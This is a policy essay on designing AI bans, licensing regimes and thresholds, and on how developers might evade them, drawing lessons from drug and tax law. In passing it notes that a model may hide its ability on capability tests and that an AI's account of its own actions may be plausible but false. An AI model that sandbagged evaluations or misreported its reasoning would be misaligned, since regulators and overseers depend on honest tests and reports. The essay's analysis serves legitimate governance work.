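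A rebuttable presumption would treat a listed trait as evidence of danger but let the developer prove that the system was safe. This would save the enforcer work and put the burden of proof on the party with the best information. The maker of a program that designs image classifiers could probably show that the program does nothing else, but nobody yet knows how to prove a general-purpose model safe. A presumption would therefore allow many narrow tools but few general ones, and a developer would not know whether its evidence was good enough until a court or regulator decided.

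The US Constitution also limits presumptions in criminal cases, because the state must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for deliberate homicide because the trial judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The jury might have thought that the defendant had to disprove intent. Congress could try to avoid this problem by leaving danger out of the definition of the crime and making safety a defence, as the Court had allowed for a different defence in *Patterson v. New York* (1977). Using presumptions only for civil fines would be simpler.

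### Bans that end and bans that a licence can lift

When a ban has a fixed expiry date, its supporters have to convince legislators to renew it. But developers can't tell whether a project that is illegal this year will be lawful next year.

The recent American proposals tie their temporary bans to events instead of dates. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would last until the new department was running and had written its rules. Khanna's ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency had approved the activity. This keeps a ban from lapsing before anything has replaced it. But if Congress created an agency and then failed to fund it, a temporary ban could become permanent, and developers could do nothing to end it. A deadline for the government would reduce that risk. Hawley's bill, for example, would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up its testing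 programme.

Licensing allows exceptions to a ban, one system at a time. The developer must show that its system qualifies, and a harmless project that a flat ban would prohibit is only delayed. Several proposals from the autumn of 2026 combine a ban with licensing or compulsory testing.

| Proposal | What needs approval or testing | Who checks | What is banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | Release without approval |
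| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal and external deployment | Government evaluators inside the companies | Deploying a model that fails federal standards or that the Commerce Secretary blocks |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Use and deployment | Independent testers | The most dangerous systems, outright |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Training and deployment | A federal agency, with independent auditors inside the companies | Self-improving models, until the agency approves |
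| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | Plans before development, and public deployment | A federal department | Superintelligence and systems with a precursor trait |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It says a developer would need approval before releasing a model. But a model that automates AI research does so inside the company, possibly months before anyone considers releasing it. If the Act covers only release, it would not apply to the activity that worries Casar and Khanna most.

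The SAFE AI Act draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would cover internal use too. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them for anything. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a company to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limits on what goes into developing a model, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think this power, combined with the power to require human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

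This is a more flexible way to control self-improvement than the list in the Sanders and Casar bill. For example, CAISI might let a company's agents write code and run experiments but require a person to decide when to train a new model. It could tighten the limits if tests went badly. Developers would have less certainty, because they would not know the limits until CAISI set them, and the limits could change later.

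The draft splits the burden of proof between companies and the government. Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, wants companies to be "able to show they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The government would have to justify an emergency order, which Jacobs says is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Jacobs also describes the penalties for violations as civil, so they should deter fewer engineers from lawful work than the threat of prison would.

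The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright. The advantage of testing is that a developer whose system is included by mistake loses only the time and money the test takes. A mistaken ban would take away the whole system, so the boundary between testing and a ban needs the most careful drafting. The most dangerous systems may also be among the most useful. If the boundary depends on traits such as skill at hacking, developers will have the same arguments about it as they do about the Sanders and Casar list.

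### Capture, caution and delay

Critics of licensing worry that large companies will turn it to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. They have some grounds for suspicion, since OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts this history. A licence costs roughly the same for large and small applicants. If approval cost $20 million per model, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earned $20 billion and half for one that earned $40 million.

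Supporters can answer that a law can exempt small developers, as the state disclosure laws do for their strictest duties. Khanna's agency would focus on four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Khanna told CNBC that he based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, not on requests from AI executives. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) is glad that the biggest companies want regulation, and argues that only legislation can make all of them accept independent monitors.

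Capture can also make a law too weak. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft bill read like the company's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns" and feared that passing it would forestall stronger regulation. A legislator therefore can't learn much from a leading developer's support for a rule, and would do better to ask how much the rule would burden that developer.

Another criticism is that licensing officials will be too cautious, a complaint long made about drug regulators. Written standards help because an official who refuses a licence must identify the standard the model failed, and the developer can appeal. AI officials may also face pressure to approve too much. CSIS describes a federal government worried about overregulation and its chilling effects, and President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".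 An agency that answers to a president with that view might hesitate to delay an American model.

Delay is the most practical objection. Suppose five companies each submit six models a year, and a team of evaluators needs 40 working days for each model. One team can finish about six models a year, so the agency needs five teams. With only three, it would complete 18 of the 30 reviews each year. After two years, 24 models would be waiting, and a new applicant would wait 16 months for its review to start.

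If companies may release a model unless the agency objects, a shortage of staff doesn't create a queue, but it leaves many models unexamined. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a proposed requirement for assessments before release would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from nothing. That favours the SAFE AI Act's evaluators over the outside organisations in the MONITOR Act, provided the government can hire enough skilled people.

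Any licensing system also takes time to set up. Most of the SAFE AI Act draft would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. During those months, companies could continue as they do now unless the Commerce Secretary issued emergency orders, which the draft would allow almost immediately. The Sanders and Casar bill would stop advanced development until the new department was ready, so a slow start would delay developers' work and its benefits rather than expose the public to risk. Congress could divide the burden between developers and the public by banning only fully automated AI research at first and ending the ban on the day the evaluators started work.

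## How each kind of rule is evaded

Narrowing a ban spares harmless work, but it also makes the ban's limits clearer to companies, which can then change their conduct just enough to fall outside the wording. A harm-based standard has no such boundary, so a defendant disputes the proof instead. It can argue that somebody else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that the danger is not imminent, and it can make sure few records exist to contradict it.

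Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is getting around a rule lawfully, from evasion, which is breaking a rule and hiding it. Both have a long history in drug law and tax law.

### Drugs designed around the law

Drug laws usually ban molecules by name, so a chemist who slightly alters a banned molecule may have a legal product with much the same effect. The opioid fentanyl has thousands of possible variants. Between 2015 and February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) banned 17 of them individually, according to its *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). DEA officials told the Government Accountability Office that even an emergency ban typically took more than a year, and that more variants appeared in the meantime (*Synthetic Opioids*, 2021).

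Congress tried to solve this problem in 1986 with the Analogue Act. *Flashback to the Federal Analog Act of 1986* (Kau, 2008) treats the Act as a mixture of rules and standards. The Act bans an unlisted drug if its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to a listed drug's, its actual or intended effect is at least substantially similar, and the seller intends it for human consumption. Some sellers responded by labelling their drugs "not for human consumption" and selling them as bath salts or plant food.

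The Act made minor alterations riskier for chemists, but gave prosecutors much more to prove. Officials told GAO that trials become a "battle of the experts". Nobody can ethically test these drugs on people, so each side's scientists have to extrapolate their effects, and juries may disagree about whether the same substance is an analogue. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that some drugs escape the test because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several classes of drug. Federal appeals judges have accepted "substantially similar" as clear enough for a criminal law, a standard that Montana's speed clause did not meet.

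In February 2018 the DEA imposed a class-wide ban on any unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change. Laboratory reports of variants that the DEA had not banned by name fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in the next two years. Much of this drop occurred because the DEA had banned 11 variants by name shortly before the class-wide ban, which excluded 5,065 later reports of those variants from the count. Including them reduces the fall from 89% to about 17%. GAO did not determine what caused the decline, and China had introduced its own class-wide ban in 2019. The DEA did identify fewer new variants, with 26 in the 25 months before its class-wide ban and 12 in the 30 months after it.

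Congress made the class-wide ban on fentanyl-related substances permanent in July 2025. Critics say the ban may include inactive substances while leaving out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Dealers can also mix fentanyl with other drugs instead of finding a new molecule. GAO reported in 2026 that deaths from fentanyl mixed with veterinary tranquillisers had increased in recent years.

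Britain went further with its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which bans the supply of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol and caffeine. A chemist cannot evade this ban by slightly changing a drug's molecular structure. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 shops had stopped selling the drugs and that use among adults had fallen considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24. The reviewers thought the ban was probably the main reason, though they had no comparison group because it applied everywhere at once.

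The Act ended open sales but not the trade. Street dealers became the main source, use remained high among prisoners and homeless people, and new substances kept appearing. The Home Office suggests that chemists may still want to escape Britain's older drug law, which has heavier penalties. Critics writing in The Conversation said that synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, had become stronger and more expensive since the bans. The Home Office also found them stronger, but noted the same trend worldwide.

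### Why clear tax rules need a vague one behind them

The law professor David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why precise rules attract avoidance. Legislators write rules for common transactions and accept that the rules will treat some unusual ones wrongly. Those mistakes do little harm if the unusual transactions stay rare. But taxpayers choose their transactions, so once an adviser finds an unusual deal that escapes tax, other clients copy it and it stops being rare.

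Suppose a tax rule gives the wrong answer for one deal in 10,000, and that mistake costs the government $1 million. If 500 more companies copy the deal, the government loses another $500 million. In arguing for rules, Kaplow takes the mix of conduct as given, but well-advised companies can change the mix by copying the deals that a rule gets wrong.

Legislators can respond with another rule for each new scheme, which makes the law longer and opens further gaps. Weisbach prefers to put a general anti-avoidance standard behind the rules. Courts would apply it only to unusual cases, and the rules could stay simple because legislators would not have to anticipate every trick. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer tried to turn a dividend into a more lightly taxed gain by passing shares through a company that existed for six days. She had followed the statute's wording, but the Supreme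 Court disregarded the company because it had no business purpose. Congress added a version of this approach to the tax code in 2010. Where that provision applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and have a substantial purpose besides saving federal income tax.

Anti-abuse doctrines make the law less certain. Choi writes in *The substantive canons of tax law* that judges have applied them inconsistently, and that some scholars consider them judicial inventions that contradict the statutory text. Choi would turn the doctrines into presumptions about how to read a tax statute, which the statute's text or purpose could rebut.

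### Ways round the lines in AI law

The clearest documented avoidance in AI involves chips, and it was lawful. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600 but was otherwise much the same. It later sold a similar version of its next chip, the H800. In October 2023 the government rewrote the limits to cover both. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train the model that made it famous.

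There appears to be no comparable record of a developer designing a model to stay below a legal threshold. The table separates what has happened from what critics expect.

| Legal line | Way round it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export limits | Redesign the chip to fall just below them | Documented |
| 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ training operations | Reach similar ability with less training | Documented, but apparently for commercial reasons |
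| $500 million in revenue | Divide the work between companies | Predicted |
| A country's borders | Release or develop the model elsewhere | Documented for releases; predicted for development |
| "Placing on the market" | Use the model only inside the company | An untested legal argument |

Training thresholds have already missed capable models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons before answering, along with a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). OpenAI had good commercial reasons to build a cheap, capable model, so this is evidence that the threshold was poor, but not that OpenAI was trying to avoid it.

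*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every threshold regime it surveys counts the computing used to train a model but not the computing the model uses to answer questions. An ability that would otherwise require 10²⁶ training operations might require only 10²⁴ if the model does more work on each answer, which would put the model below both the European and American thresholds. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's outputs. Maldonado points out that the March 2026 amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed a provision covering distilled models.

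Even the count of computing used to train a model is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs or the computing used to generate artificial training data. If states answer differently, the same model could exceed the threshold in one state but not in another.

A more deliberate tactic is to divide the work. A developer could spread a training run across several cloud providers to keep each part below a reporting threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting bank deposits to escape money-laundering checks. A company could also divide its revenue among subsidiaries, but California's SB 53 already counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates. Regulators would find it harder to deal with an independent contractor that trains a model and sells it to the larger company.

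A company can escape a country's rules by leaving only if it can do without customers there. Meta complained of regulatory uncertainty in the EU, and its licence for the Llama 3.2 models, released in 2024, then excluded companies based there from using the versions that process images. But a company that moves its laboratories abroad and keeps selling to Europeans remains under the AI Act, which can apply when people use a system's output in the EU. The threat to leave is more credible from a developer that wants its AI mainly for its own research.

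Such a developer might not have to leave, because the AI Act applies to general-purpose models "placed on the market", and a company could argue that a model it uses only internally has not been. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the opposing argument. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, treats a model inside such a system as placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) identifies two exclusions that might also apply, for scientific research and for testing before release. No court has decided how these provisions fit together. California avoids much of this argument by requiring large developers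 to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state.

### Disputing harm, cause and danger

Tobacco companies are the best-known example of resisting a rule that depends on proof of harm. Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the early 1950s, and the industry spent decades disputing them. A 1969 internal memo at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson contained the line "Doubt is our product." The companies could resist regulation by keeping the question open, without having to prove that cigarettes were safe.

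AI developers may find it easier to keep such a question open, and they may often be right that the answer is unclear. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes a supply chain in which the developer knows a model's weaknesses and its customers know how they will use it, but neither knows both. Some risks arise only when several companies' products interact. Each company can then truthfully say that it did not foresee the harm. An AI system's explanation of its own actions is little help, because it may be plausible but false. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst, whom the paper cites, thinks that many, perhaps most, AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system reached its decision.

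A company can also avoid creating evidence by not testing for danger, as chemical makers could under America's 1976 law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for them, so a capability ban has the same weakness as a harm-based standard. Compulsory testing by outsiders would help under either kind of rule.

A developer could evade a requirement that harm be imminent, such as the one in Anthropic's draft bill, by adding another filter whenever someone defeated the existing ones and arguing that the danger had passed. The model would stay in use throughout. Nobody has tried this yet, because the bill is not law.

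### Regulating the company instead of the model

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose making thresholds harder to escape by covering companies instead of models. In their example, a law would apply to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general AI. It could then cover everything such a company does, including small models, internal use and the protection of trade secrets. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies are a more stable target because developers change their models almost weekly.

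This would remove several of the disputes above. Lawyers would no longer have to decide whether an updated model was a new one, and keeping a training run below 10²⁶ operations would no longer help a company avoid the rules. A company might still divide its spending among subsidiaries, but American courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common control tests in banking. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be easy to notice.

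They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold, and admit they have no very good answer to it. Ball expects an ability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today, the amount of spending that triggers the law, would cost $10 million in two years. Regulating companies therefore suits dangers that appear first at the frontier, where a year or two of warning is valuable. It also leaves open whether the covered companies should face bans or harm-based standards.

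### Looking for AI's equivalent of plutonium

In September 2025 a lawyer argued on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, that many proposed bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would fail because they define AGI by its outcome, as whatever could lead to human extinction. According to *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, such a ban could take effect only after the disaster, when nobody would be left to enforce it. The lawyer proposes that the law instead forbid measurable precursors and impose strict liability for crossing the line. The model is nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Without similar thresholds, the lawyer argues, company lawyers would look for grey areas, as they do in tax law, and companies would treat fines as a business expense.

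The argument is too strong in one respect. A ban on whatever "could" cause extinction is a ban on risk, and courts can punish risk before harm occurs, as Montana's did when they convicted Stanko of reckless driving, but the risk is hard to prove. The post also says that the AI Act's bans apply only once harm has become measurable, which is wrong for the bans on face scraping and emotion recognition.

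The International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear figures, which it calls "significant quantities", are roughly the amounts of material from which it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. They set the size of loss that inspectors must be able to detect. They are not quite bans either, because countries may lawfully hold far more if inspectors can account for it.

Quantity thresholds for nuclear material work because a bomb needs one of a few materials, which are hard to make and which inspectors can weigh. Critics have long argued that the thresholds are too high, but the physics behind them doesn't change from year to year. The closest equivalents in AI lack at least one of these advantages.

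| Candidate | Can an inspector measure it? | Does the danger depend on it? | Will the limit go out of date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, by weight | Yes, unless the bomb uses uranium | Very slowly |
| Advanced chips | Yes, by counting them | Largely, for now | Yes, as developers need fewer |
| Training operations | Only with access to records | Less than it used to | Yes |
| Score on a capability test | Yes, but a model may hide its ability | Depends on the test | Yes |
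| An unauthorised copy | Yes, once someone finds it | Only for some dangers | No, because the limit is zero |

Chips are comparatively easy to regulate, because few companies can make the best ones and large clusters are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) says training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model below the threshold is safe. Spreading training over many small sites would undermine the first condition. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more ordinary businesses.

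Test scores are precise, but limits based on them become outdated. A reader commenting on *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the version of the post on the lawyer's own site, proposed several limits, including a ban on training models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% in March 2023. The lawyer's examples of precursors are abilities such as autonomous replication and systematic deception, which are closer to the danger but have no agreed unit of measurement. So far AI has nothing as measurable as fissile material. A ban on an act needs no such unit, because an inspector only has to find one unauthorised copy.

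### A short list with something behind it

Experience with drug and tax law favours combining the two kinds of rule. A legislature could ban a few well-defined acts, such as unauthorised copying, and add a general clause against any arrangement whose main purpose is to get round the list. A developer that used a contractor to run the forbidden copy would then break the law even if the list mentioned only developers.

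A purpose test would not have covered o1-mini, which OpenAI had ordinary reasons to build. To keep up with changes in technology, a ban instead needs an agency that can update the list. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's computing thresholds without new legislation. The DEA's emergency listings took more than a year, which suggests that such a power also needs deadlines. Its class-wide order was supposed to last two years, but Congress kept extending it until it had lasted more than seven. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, the DEA did not make the order permanent, probably because nobody knew the effects of thousands of the chemicals it covered. An AI agency should be able to remove an item as quickly as it adds one. The 2025 fentanyl law provides no fast way to remove a substance that turns out to be harmless.

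A general clause would worry honest developers less if they could ask beforehand how the agency would apply it. Another reader of the lawyer's post, who works in Tokyo, said that Japan's tax authority similarly publishes answers to companies' questions, while keeping its lines deliberately vague and refusing to be bound by an answer if a company exploits it in bad faith. That is one person's impression, and the approach depends on companies trusting the officials. Legislators could reduce the danger of arbitrary enforcement by attaching only civil penalties to the general clause and reserving prison for breaches of the list. But if the gap between the penalties is too wide, companies will have a reason to change their conduct so that only the clause covers it, as the Home Office suspects chemists do.

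To deter a violation, a fine must also exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. If a violation is worth $500 million and the enforcer discovers one in four, the fine has to be more than $2 billion. At the same detection rate, the AI Act's top fine of 7% of turnover would deter a company with €20 billion in turnover only from violations worth less than €350 million. California's maximum of $1 million would deter only violations worth less than $250,000, though filing a report late may not gain a company much more than that. Raising a fine beyond what the company can pay adds no deterrence.

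A court can instead take away the gain. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition, and required the company to delete the models it had built with their photos. An order like that would remove most of the reward for evading a ban if the developer still had the only copies.
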